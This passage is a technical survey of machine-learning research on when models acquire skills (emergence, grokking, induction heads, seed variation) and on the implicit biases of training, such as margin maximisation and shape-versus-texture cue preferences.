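| At least one success in 128 attempts | Met with 27% probability | Almost certainly met | Probably new |
| At least one success in 1,024 attempts | Met with 92% probability | Almost certainly met | Probably already present |
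| Success rate of at least 12.5% | Not met | Met | New |
| Success rate of at least 50% | Not met | Not met | Still absent |

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that zero successes in 128 attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. A rate that low may be negligible if a user makes only a few attempts, but not if someone is willing to make thousands.

The results also depend on the choice of problems. Yue and colleagues' base model could solve about two thirds of its competition problems within 256 attempts, so reinforcement learning had a lot of existing ability to make more reliable. Wang and colleagues' 22.6% refers only to problems that the base models had never solved. The two findings are therefore compatible. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* reports a similar view, that reinforcement learning mostly improves selection where the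 base model already succeeds and may produce new behaviour near the limit of its ability.

A tester could also test Wang and colleagues' interpretation without any training, by giving the base model one step at a time, sampling 100 answers, and passing the most common one on to the next step. If the right answer comes up 30% of the time and no wrong answer more than 10%, the right one will nearly always be the most common. A base model that solved five-step problems this way would have lacked only reliability before training. If it still failed, because a wrong answer was more common than the right one at some step, training must have corrected the step itself.

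## Testing when a skill was acquired

When training raises a model's success rate on five-step problems from 0.24% to 16.8%, whether the model has acquired a new skill, and when, depends on the success rate chosen as the threshold. To find when a skill appears, researchers compare checkpoints from one training run or finished models of different sizes. In both cases, some scores stay near zero or near chance for a long time and then rise sharply. In 2022, Wei and colleagues called abilities emergent if larger language models have them and smaller ones don't. Researchers have argued ever since about whether the jumps are real.

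### How a metric can create a jump

Suppose a model's answer consists of ten tokens, the words or pieces of words that language models read and write, and the marking rule accepts it only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability $p^{10}$:

| Accuracy per token | Share of answers with all ten right |
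|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

When per-token accuracy rises from 80% to 95%, the exact-match score rises from 11% to 60%. A plot of exact matches would show a sudden jump even if the model had improved steadily.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that emergent abilities are an artefact of this kind. According to Quanta Magazine, they chose new metrics for addition problems and found that larger models got progressively more digits right, with no sudden jump. Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

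Exact match is still a useful metric, because someone who needs a ten-digit sum gets a usable answer 11% of the time from one model and 60% of the time from the other. The argument is that such a jump needn't reflect a sudden change inside the model, and that per-token accuracy might have predicted it.

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that some tasks, such as modular arithmetic, still show jumps under the alternative metrics. It also criticises the score that Schaeffer and colleagues used to decide which results count as emergent. If four models of increasing size scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% on a task, their emergence score would be 8.5, the total rise of 85 points divided by the median step of 10. This is below the threshold for emergence, even though the last step is a jump of 70 points.

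Smooth metrics can also hide sudden gains in individual skills. Barez and colleagues describe a model of learning in which a network acquires many small skills, each abruptly but at a different time. With 100 equally important skills, the average score would rise one point at a time and look almost smooth.

### Thresholds in pretraining loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by pretraining loss instead of size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested checkpoints on 12 benchmarks. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size.

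On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, they were no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to rise. These four were MMLU and C-Eval, which consist of four-option exam questions, and English and Chinese versions of a set of maths word problems.

Du and colleagues then replaced accuracy on MMLU and C-Eval with continuous metrics. The probability of the right option also began to improve only below the threshold. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, improved earlier, but Du and colleagues point out that this needn't mean progress on the task. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 25% and one wrong option 75%. Its Brier score is $0.75^2+0.75^2=1.125$. If it instead spreads its probability evenly over all four options, the score improves to 0.75,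 although the right option still has only 25%.

This is good evidence against the view that thresholded metrics cause every jump. The evidence is weaker for the maths problems because the continuous comparison covered only the exam questions. The figure of 2.2 also applies only to this text mixture and tokenizer.

The flat stretch might reflect the format of the questions instead of the knowledge they test. A model that hasn't learned to answer with a letter could give the right letter 25% of the time even if it has learned the material. But the format can't be the whole explanation, because scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, rose from the start. Du and colleagues suspect that the four late benchmarks are harder.

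### Success and failure across seeds

Most plots of skill against model size show one training run per size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small transformers per size on two tasks. For addition, they trained models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, with 200 seeds for each model size. These models wrote their answers backwards and received hints about the position of each digit. For counting, they trained models on sequences of up to 30 items and tested them on 60, with 250 seeds.

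At many model sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one that generalised well to longer problems and one that did so poorly. As models grew, the share of successful runs and their average score both rose gradually. But the most common score jumped, because at some size the successful cluster became the larger one.

Suppose successful runs score 90% and failed runs 0%, and the chance of success at five model sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average score over many runs rises evenly from 9% to 81%. A researcher who trains one model of each size has a 57% chance of seeing a single clean jump, and will otherwise nearly always see the scores go up and down. Zhao and colleagues found both smooth and abrupt curves on the counting task by following different seeds across model sizes. But using the same seed doesn't meaningfully connect models of different sizes, so each curve is a series of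 separate draws.

The runs still formed clusters when exact match, which is all-or-nothing, was replaced with a continuous measure: the highest loss on any token of the right answer, averaged over the test problems. This suggests that the clusters did not come from the marking. The dispute between emergence and mirage therefore leaves out the possibility that individual runs really differ sharply while the chance of success changes smoothly.

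Size still affected whether addition models generalised to longer numbers. Models with a single layer never did, however wide they were. Successful runs appeared suddenly at three layers when Zhao and colleagues varied the depth, and at two attention heads per layer when they varied the width. Successful runs were a majority only at larger sizes, so an experiment with one run per size would probably overestimate the minimum size needed for the skill.

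Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. They reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values and trained the whole model further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture:

| Share of MMLU data | Accuracy on MMLU across 80 runs |
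|---|---|
| 5% | Near 0% for most runs |
| 10% | Two clusters, one near 0% and one at 25% or more |
| Above 20% | Around or above 25% for all runs |

With 10% MMLU data, the loss also formed two clusters, but the ordinary training loss formed only one. A statistical test rejected a single cluster for the former (p < 0.001). A model three times as large reached about 25% in every run on the same mixture.

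Guessing scores 25%, so the clusters differ mainly in whether a model produces a valid answer at all. The models had also known how to answer such questions before the reset. The experiment therefore shows that chance can decide whether a model recovers a response format, but it does not show that chance decides what a language model learns in pretraining. The addition and counting results are better evidence about acquisition, though they come from much smaller models.

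At a given size, a claim of acquisition may need to be stated as a probability over runs, such as "60% of runs with this design produce a model that can add 40-digit numbers". One run is weak evidence about that probability, since a single run can fail even when 95% of runs succeed. Even ten successes in ten runs show only that the success rate is probably above 74%. The largest models are usually trained only once. A claim that such a model acquired a skill can still be true, but it doesn't show that another run of the same size would acquire it.

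The date of acquisition varies too. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues studied ten runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models with published checkpoints, in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026). One task was to continue a repeated string of digits, and they dated the skill to the first checkpoint at which the right token was the most probable. All ten runs succeeded at the two largest sizes, while some smaller models never did. Larger models succeeded earlier on average, but the dates differed between seeds. The probability of the right token also rose sharply between neighbouring checkpoints, so the choice of threshold didn't create the jump.

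### A mechanism that forms before the score changes

A skill's mechanism can develop while every test score stays flat. The clearest case is grokking, in which a network fits its training data early and generalises only after much more training. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a small transformer trained to add numbers modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112, so 60 + 70 gives 17. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon got all of these right, but it did badly on the remaining pairs until about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

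Nanda and colleagues first worked out how the finished network adds. It turns each number into an angle on a circle, adds the angles, and gives each possible answer $c$ a score that depends on

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right)$$

This is largest when $c$ is the right answer. The network uses five values of $k$, called key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With only one frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. For example, with $k=14$, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. With $k=35$, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If all five frequencies count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and this wrong one about 1.4.

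Removing any key frequency from the network's output made its predictions much worse, while removing everything except the key frequencies improved them. Nanda and colleagues turned these two ablations into progress measures, which track how far a mechanism has developed, and applied them to earlier checkpoints:

- **Restricted loss** is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the output. It falls as the addition algorithm develops.
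- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training pairs when the key frequencies are missing. Memorised answers should survive this, because they are spread over many frequencies, so a rise means that the network relies more on the algorithm.

| Epochs | Loss on new pairs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High | The network memorises the training pairs |
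| 1,400–9,400 | High | Rises | Starts to fall | The algorithm forms |
| 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling | The network sheds the memorised answers |

The sudden improvement therefore came after most of the algorithm was in place. Nanda and colleagues attribute the last phase to weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights during training. The algorithm needs smaller weights than the memorised answers do, and the networks didn't grok without weight decay or something similar.

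Restricted loss is also a form of elicitation, since it measures how well the network adds when its output is filtered. The filter contributes to this performance because it keeps only terms that depend on the sum of the two numbers. But restricted loss stayed high during memorisation, so the filter can't create the skill by itself.

The main limitation is that the researcher can find the key frequencies only by analyzing the finished network. Nanda and colleagues say that their measures can't predict when the transition will happen. They also studied a single narrow task, and explaining how the network solved it took a lot of manual work.

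### Induction heads

The best-known case in language models is completing a repeated sequence. If a text contains A B C and later A B, a model can predict C by looking back to what followed B the first time. This takes two attention heads in different layers. A previous-token head records the preceding token at each position. An induction head then finds a position whose recorded token matches the current token and copies the token at that position.

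*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) linked induction heads to a sudden change early in training. Its measure, as Barez and colleagues explain it, is the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th. If these losses are 2.6 and 3.0, the score is −0.4, which means the longer context helped. The score changed abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, when induction heads formed, while the overall loss showed only a small bump.

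Two events that happen at the same time may share a cause, so the study included several checks. No scheduled change in the training settings coincided with the transition, and small models trained on other data went through it too. After the transition, models got worse at predicting the next token when an earlier token reappeared but was followed by a different one, which is the mistake that copying should produce. The most informative check changed the architecture so that every head could directly use information about the previous token. One-layer models, which otherwise never showed the improvement, now acquired it, and deeper models acquired it sooner. The architecture change therefore affected when the improvement appeared, which an ablation of the finished model couldn't have shown.

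Ablating a fully trained model can mislead about how it acquired a skill. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), small transformers solved a matching task with 99.99% accuracy. Cutting the direct path from the first layer's heads to the output reduced this only to 99.98%, so those heads seemed to matter only through what they passed to the second layer. The same cut at earlier checkpoints showed that they had contributed directly to the output early in training.

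*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tested whether previous-token heads appear before copying does in public models. It measured copying by how much better a model predicts a random sequence when the sequence repeats. After 1.07 billion tokens, Pythia models had clear previous-token heads but gained almost no advantage from repetition, at 0.022 nats (natural-log units). At the next stage the advantage was 9.7 nats, which multiplies the probability of the right token by about 16,000. Predictions for two versions of OLMo, another open model family, were registered in advance, and both held. If copying had come first in either version, the claim would have been refuted.

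An observer can infer from the known order that copying may be near, but not how near. In one OLMo version, the previous-token heads were present at 1 billion tokens and copying had passed its threshold at 21 billion, with no measurements reported in between. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) derived that the time until an induction head emerges in a simplified transformer grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the length should make it take about four times as long. Their derivation does not establish whether this holds in ordinary language models.

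### Interventions that work before prompts do

A network may also acquire a skill before ordinary requests bring it out. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* using small diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. They trained the models on large red, large blue and small red circles, with 2,048 images of each, and then asked for small blue circles. A model counts as able to alter a concept, such as colour, if it can change that concept in a class it was trained on to produce a class it wasn't trained on.

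Each request is a vector that specifies colour and size. Early in training, the models tended to get one right and the other wrong. Which one they learned first depended on concept signal, Park and colleagues' term for how much the images change when the concept changes. For instance, the models learned colour faster when the contrast between red and blue was strong.

Park and colleagues plotted the models' accuracy on colour against their accuracy on size as training progressed. The curves first headed towards one of the familiar classes and then turned sharply towards small blue circles. From about this turn onwards, the researchers could make the models draw small blue circles by altering the vectors that tell them what to draw. Ordinary requests for these circles succeeded only substantially later.

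The interventions began to work only at the turn, rather than working throughout training, which is evidence that the altered vectors did not supply the skill themselves. However, the models were tiny and involved only two or three concepts. Park and colleagues hypothesize that larger generative models acquire hidden skills in the same way.

Baherwani and colleagues ran a similar test on language models. They took the checkpoint just before a skill appeared and made some of its attention heads attend to the same tokens as in the next checkpoint. Changing up to 16 heads recovered most of the missing performance. On a copying task, this shows that the earlier model could use the right token once its heads attended to it, but still had to learn to find that token. It doesn't show that the model could already copy, because directing a head to the right token nearly gives away the answer.

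### Finding the date in a training run

Statistical methods can search a series of checkpoints for a change. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) applies several of them to language models' preference for grammatical over ungrammatical sentences. One is CUSUM, which subtracts the average from each measurement and keeps a running total of the differences. If the preference at six checkpoints is 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, the average is 0.3 and the running total is lowest at the third checkpoint, just before the preference rises.

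But a steady rise from 0 to 0.5 in equal steps also gives the lowest total after the third checkpoint. The method finds a date even when there was no sudden change, so a tester needs to check that a jump fits the data better than a smooth curve. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) looks for simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, such as word length and vocabulary. If the measures jump together, the result is less likely to be an artefact of one metric, although a change in the model's vocabulary could easily affect word length too.

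Widely spaced checkpoints can make separate events look simultaneous. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) used ten checkpoints from each of three models with about a billion parameters. In one model, induction heads appeared at the same checkpoint as heads that attend mostly to the start of the text, but according to the study, more closely spaced checkpoints might separate the two. Checkpoints can therefore date a skill only to the interval between the last checkpoint that failed the test and the first that passed.

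A continuous measure can also rise when the model hasn't acquired the skill. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) tracked the probability that a language model would produce the token that starts a call to an external tool. This probability rose for a while in the last phase of training, but it rose whether or not the prompt called for a tool, and the model produced no well-formed call at any of ten checkpoints, with five attempts at each. Comparing the token's probability on prompts that need a tool with its probability on prompts that don't would remove this error.

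Finally, models can lose skills. In the smallest Pythia model in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, the score for induction heads fell from 0.93 to 0.36 late in training. A tester who looked only at the final checkpoint would have underestimated how strong the skill had become and missed when it peaked.

### Which event is the acquisition?

These experiments measure when three different events occur: a mechanism forms, the skill can first be elicited, and the network starts to perform reliably on ordinary inputs. In the modular addition network, the mechanism began to form around epoch 1,400, but the network performed reliably only after about epoch 10,000.

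A mechanism seems to form before the model has the skill. A previous-token head is part of the mechanism for copying, but a model that has only this part can't copy. Even a complete mechanism may be too weak to determine the output. If a skill is a capacity to succeed on new instances, it is better to date it from the first checkpoint where someone can elicit it, provided the same method fails on earlier checkpoints and so can't have supplied the skill. This date depends on the method, and a better method might elicit the skill from an earlier checkpoint.

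Reliable performance is the right marker of acquisition for a company deciding when a model is ready for customers. It comes too late for someone worried about dangerous skills, because others may elicit the skill first. The gap between when a skill can first be elicited and when it becomes reliable can also help with forecasting. Barez and colleagues describe a method that briefly trains small models on a task, which makes the skill appear in weaker models than usual, and measures how this shift depends on the amount of extra training. Researchers used that relationship to predict whether the skill would appear without the extra training in models that used up to four times as much computing power.

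Barez and colleagues caution that nearly all the evidence for internal warning signs is retrospective, since researchers chose the signs after they knew what the finished network could do. A prospective test would specify, before training starts, the sign, the skill's threshold and how long after the sign the skill should appear. It would also have to count false alarms, or runs in which the sign appears but the skill never does, which requires more than one seed.

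## Testing what training prefers when the data do not decide

Two training runs that differ only in seed can produce one network that adds 40-digit numbers and another that doesn't, although both trained on the same shorter sums. The shorter sums are compatible with either outcome, so something other than the data must determine which one a run reaches. The implicit bias of training is part of the explanation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) treats this bias as selection among the weight settings that have zero training error. The path that training takes determines which of these settings the network reaches.

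Other influences can produce the same behaviour. With explicit regularisation, the developer adds a term to the training objective, such as a penalty on large weights, so that the objective favours some solutions over others. The architecture may rule a solution out, since a network that only counts words can't learn to use their order, however it is trained. The data may also favour one solution over another. If one surgeon's biography in twenty lacks the phrase "board-certified", a network that relies on the phrase makes mistakes in training.

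### A case with a theorem

The clearest results concern linear classifiers, which compute a score $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ and predict "positive" if it is above zero. Suppose the training data are a positive point (2, 1) and a negative point (−2, −1). Any weights with $2w_1+w_2>0$ classify both correctly. The usual logistic loss keeps falling as the scores move further from zero in the correct direction but never reaches zero, so training keeps making the weights larger. Doubling both weights changes no prediction, so the predictions depend only on the direction of the weights.

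Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved which direction gradient descent approaches. If some linear classifier gets every training example right, the weights converge in direction to the solution of

$$\max_{\|w\|_2\le 1}\ \min_n\ y_n\,(w\cdot x_n)$$

where $y_n$ is 1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones. This is the classifier with the largest margin, the distance from its boundary to the nearest training point. The result holds for any starting point and any sufficiently small step size.

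An example's influence on the weights shrinks exponentially with its score. If two positive examples score 10 and 12, the one nearer the boundary has about 7 times as much influence. When the weights double, the scores become 20 and 24, and the ratio rises to about 55. So as the weights grow, the examples nearest the boundary end up determining their direction.

In the two-point example, both points push the weights along (2, 1), so gradient descent that starts from zero never leaves that direction. Coordinate descent changes one weight at a time, choosing the one that most affects the loss. Here that is always $w_1$, so the weights stay along (1, 0). More generally, Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) proved in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* that gradient descent maximises the margin relative to the Euclidean length of the weights (the L2 norm), while coordinate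 descent with small enough steps maximises it relative to the sum of their absolute values (the L1 norm).

| | Gradient descent, direction (2, 1) | Coordinate descent, direction (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Training points classified correctly | Both | Both |
| Margin relative to the L2 norm | 2.24 | 2 |
| Margin relative to the L1 norm | 1.67 | 2 |
| Score for the new point (1, −3) | −1, so negative | 1, so positive |

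The data do not favour either answer for (1, −3). Soudry and colleagues contrast the implicit bias of training with explicit regularisation, because the objective includes neither the length of the weights nor the margin.

The theorem describes a limit, and training may stop far from it. Soudry and colleagues show that the loss falls as $1/t$ after $t$ steps, but the direction of the weights typically approaches its limit only as $1/\log t$. Suppose gradient descent starts from (1, −2) instead of zero. It can only add multiples of (2, 1), so after some training the weights are $(1+2c,\,-2+c)$, and the score for (1, −3) is $7-c$. The theorem guarantees that this score will eventually be negative, but $c$ passes 7 only when the loss on each training point is below $10^{-15}$, which takes more than $10^{15}$ steps at a learning rate of 0.1. In any practical run, the starting point would therefore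 determine the prediction, although it has no effect in the limit.

Other procedures depend on such details even in the limit. Gunasekar and colleagues show that gradient descent with squared loss reaches the solution nearest its starting point among those that fit the data perfectly. With AdaGrad, a method that adjusts the step size for each weight, they show that the final direction of the weights can depend on the starting point and step size.

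The solution that the Adam optimizer approaches can depend on the batch size. According to *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025), Adam maximises the margin relative to the largest single weight (the L∞ norm) when each step uses the whole dataset. When each step uses one example, it maximises the L2 margin on a constructed family of datasets. Plain gradient descent maximises the L2 margin at every batch size.

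Adam divides each update by the recent size of the gradient plus a small constant. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026) analyses both the L2 and the L∞ margin with that constant held fixed. Gradients keep shrinking on separable data. Once they are much smaller than the constant, Adam divides every update by nearly the same number, so its steps resemble those of gradient descent. A claim about implicit bias therefore needs to specify more than that the model was trained with Adam.

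### From linear classifiers to deep networks

An architecture can influence which solution training reaches without ruling any out. Suppose we train a linear model with squared loss to satisfy $2w_1+w_2=5$. Gradient descent from zero reaches (2, 1), the solution with the smallest L2 norm. If the model instead stores $u_1$ and $u_2$ and uses their squares as weights, it can still express (2, 1), but gradient descent from a very small starting point ends up near (2.5, 0), the non-negative solution with the smallest L1 norm. Zhao uses this construction to explain why neural networks, which multiply weights from different layers, may favour different solutions from a linear model.

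*Flavors of Margin* (2024) extends the margin results to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor. *Position* (2026) proposes a test of this idea for more complex networks. After training error reaches zero, the margin computed from the last hidden layer's activations, corrected for the size of the weights, should keep growing. The output layer's weights should also turn towards the largest-margin classifier for those activations. The paper cites 2020 experiments by Lyu and Li that found such trends in networks trained on small images.

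Passing this test would not show which features the hidden layers compute. A network could have the largest possible margin for a feature that records only whether "board-certified" occurs. To find out which features training favours, researchers usually train networks on data in which two cues always agree and test them on data in which the cues conflict. For example, every surgeon's biography in the training data might contain "board-certified" and describe operations, while no other biography would do either. The test biographies would have one cue without the other.

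### Digits and vehicles

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, used this design with cues of known complexity. They defined a cue's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to use the cue as well as possible. The boundary needs one piece, a single threshold, if positive examples have high values and negative ones low values, but four if the classes alternate in five bands along the scale. In their synthetic data, each coordinate could predict the label perfectly by itself, but one was simpler than the others.

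They also trained networks to separate two classes of joined images. One class had a handwritten zero above a car, and the other had a handwritten one above a truck. After training, they measured how much the networks relied on the digit or the vehicle by replacing that part of each image with the same part of a randomly chosen example, so that it no longer correlated with the label. With the digits replaced, the networks separated the classes no better than chance. Replacing the vehicles made practically no difference, even though the vehicles alone were enough to tell the classes apart.

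This result is stronger evidence for an implicit bias than most, because the experimenters made both cues perfectly predictive. They also found cases in which networks relied on a simple cue that was less predictive than the others. In one dataset, the simple cue was uninformative for 10% of the examples, so a classifier that used it alone could be right at most 95% of the time. The networks still relied on it, although the other cues allowed 100% accuracy.

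The preference for simple cues probably doesn't conflict with the theorem about large margins, although it seems to. A boundary that used all the cues would lie further from the training points, but Shah and colleagues found that the networks had small margins. The results for homogeneous networks concern the margin relative to the weights. For a linear classifier, this is also the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point, but in a deep network the two quantities are different.

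### Simple by which measure?

Shah and colleagues defined simplicity by the number of straight pieces in a rule's boundary because earlier work had left "simple" vague. But this is only one possible measure. For example, one rule might add up 3,000 pixels with different weights and apply one threshold, while another checks whether a single pixel is of medium brightness. The first rule has one straight boundary and the second has two, so the first is simpler by Shah and colleagues' definition. The second is much simpler by the number of inputs or the length of a written description. A network that learned either rule could therefore count as evidence for a simplicity bias, depending on the measure.

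Other researchers measure simplicity differently. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) discusses evidence that networks first learn functions that change slowly as the input changes, but it uses "model-perceived complexity" as its own measure. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that "feature" also has no general, rigorous definition. They think this is why experiments use artificial combinations, such as digits and vehicles, whose features are easier to specify.

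If researchers call a cue simple because networks learn it first, then "training prefers simple cues" is true by definition. They can avoid this by measuring the cue before the training run whose outcome they want to predict. In 2021, Lovering, Jha and colleagues did so for pretrained language models. Using a codelength like Voita and Titov's, they measured how easily a probe could extract each cue from the model before further training. They also measured how consistently the cue occurred with the label in the new training data. Together, these measurements helped predict how much the trained model relied on the cue. Ease of extraction is a better candidate than simplicity for this kind of test because it is measured on the network itself, so the same cue can be easy for one pretrained model and hard for another.

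Researchers can also measure how strong a bias is by varying how consistently a cue matches the class. In their coloured images, Lovering and Pavlick varied how often the colour matched the class, from chance level to 90%, 99% and 100%. At 100%, a network can fit the training data using colour alone. At 99%, about 10 of the 1,000 images in each class contradict the colour rule. A researcher could gradually add exceptions and record how many it takes before most trained networks stop following colour on the test, with a higher number indicating a stronger bias.

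### Shape against texture

The best-known conflict test uses cues from natural photographs. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. CNNs, or convolutional neural networks, apply the same small filters across a whole image. The score, called shape bias, is

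$$\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}$$

where $n_s$ and $n_t$ are the numbers of answers that match the shape and the texture. People scored 95.9%. ResNet-50, a standard CNN trained on the photographs of ImageNet, scored 22.1%. When Geirhos and colleagues trained the same architecture on a version of ImageNet that replaced the original textures with the styles of paintings, the score rose to 81%.

These networks clearly answered differently from people, but this doesn't show that training favours texture when shape and texture predict the labels equally well, because ImageNet wasn't designed to meet that condition. Geirhos and colleagues report that a network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for ResNet-50. Local detail is therefore highly informative about the labels, which may partly explain the low score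 of the networks compared with people.

The score also has problems. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same shape bias as one that recognises 80% and 20%, though only the second makes much use of either cue. They also object that testers usually ignore labels outside a small set. With every label allowed, the CNNs they tested gave the shape's label for 4% of the images and the texture's label for 21%, on average. With the restricted set, the figures were 20% and 30%. On these averages, shape's share of the matching answers rises from 16% to 40% for the same networks and images.

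Kim and colleagues' alternative uses separate images for shape and texture and scores recognition of each cue across all the labels. This better measures how well a network can use each cue, but because the cues never conflict, it can't show which one would determine the network's answer if they did.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed cues instead of setting them against each other. They smoothed away texture while keeping edges, or cut the image into a grid and shuffled the pieces to destroy shape. An ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without texture and 83% after large pieces were shuffled. When the pieces were small, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, meaning the form of an object's parts.

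However, the interventions weren't equally strong. By Burgert and colleagues' own measures, smoothing left about 52% of the texture, while fine shuffling left about 18% of the shape, so a network that relied equally on both would probably lose more accuracy from the shuffling. Their result still shows that the networks can manage with much less texture than the phrase "texture bias" suggests. It doesn't contradict Geirhos and colleagues' observation that networks usually follow texture when it conflicts with shape, because a network may follow one cue in a conflict and still do well without it.

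### Which part of training is responsible?

A conflict test on one trained network shows what that network does. To attribute the behaviour to the optimiser, the architecture or the data, researchers have to train more networks and change one of these at a time. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, did this for texture. Standard training shows the network randomly chosen crops of each photograph, some of which contain only a small part of the object. Hermann and colleagues suspected that this made shape less useful, so they varied the crops along with other distortions:

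| Network and training | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard random crops | 19.5% |
| VGG16, same crops | 11.2% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, same crops | 23.1% |
| AlexNet, same crops | 28.2% |
| ResNet-50, central crops only | 28.4% |
| ResNet-50, random crops with colour distortion, blur and noise | 36.1% |
| ResNet-50, the same distortions but stronger, larger crops and longer training | 62.2% |

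Changing the architecture moved the score by less than 10 points from ResNet-50's 19.5%, while changing how training presented the images moved it by up to 43 points. Only the last 7 of those points came from training three times as long, and the rest came from the images. The modified network was also less accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs, at 71.1% instead of 76.6%. Hermann and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they changed two optimiser settings, the learning rate and weight decay.

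Burgert and colleagues' results also suggest that reliance on local shape depends on training rather than architecture. A ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62% of its accuracy after fine shuffling, compared with 28% for the ordinary version. They also tested vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and use attention to combine them, and found that some modern architectures depended less on local shape. But modern architectures usually come with modern training recipes, so comparing a published transformer with an old CNN changes both at once. Comparing the two versions of ResNet-50 is cleaner because they share an architecture.

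Hermann and colleagues give another reason to think that the architecture doesn't cause texture bias. They trained CNNs on large letters made up of small copies of other letters, with either the large letter (shape) or the small one (texture) as the right answer. The networks learned shape at least as accurately as texture, and AlexNet needed less data to learn shape than texture. This shows that CNNs can learn shape easily, but not that they would rely on it when both cues are available. Shah and colleagues' networks ignored cues that could also be learned quickly. A more direct test would be to train networks on figures whose large and small letters always match (a large A made of small As), and then test them on figures where the letters differ.

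#### Variation between seeds

All these comparisons rely on repeated runs giving similar results. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) tested this by training 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. Their accuracy on new sentences like those in training ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%.

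The same copies differed widely on sentence pairs designed to expose a shortcut. A model that relies on shared words will classify "the doctor visited the lawyer" as implying "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on pairs like this ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing gives 50%. Someone who trained a single copy might have reported either that it relied entirely on shared words or that it had some sensitivity to word order. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work that divided the copies into a group that used syntax and a group that used the shortcut. The groups occupied separate low-loss regions of the space of possible weights, much as successful and failed runs formed separate clusters in the addition experiments.

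Some variation between seeds comes from the test rather than the networks, because a finite test set will by chance suit some networks better than others. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) trained two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on another sentence task. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, which the paper estimates would fall to 0.21 on an unlimited test set. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of its variation came from differences between the networks. Test noise can't explain the range from 0% to 66.2%, since even a test of 100 sentences would add a standard deviation of at most 5 points.

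As with skill acquisition, a claim about a training procedure's preference therefore has to state the share of runs that show it, such as "at least 80% of runs follow the shared words". The 100 copies of BERT all started from the same pretrained weights, so they can't show how much the preference would vary across pretraining runs.

Comparisons between training procedures need repeated runs for the same reason. Suppose networks trained with gradient descent follow shape on 60% of conflicting images, networks trained with Adam do so on 50%, and the standard deviation between seeds is 15 points. With one run of each, the 10-point gap is smaller than the typical difference between two runs of the same procedure. With 20 runs of each, the standard error of the difference is $15\sqrt{2/20}$, or about 4.7 points. The gap is then reasonable evidence that the optimiser matters, provided the data,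 architecture and amount of training were the same.

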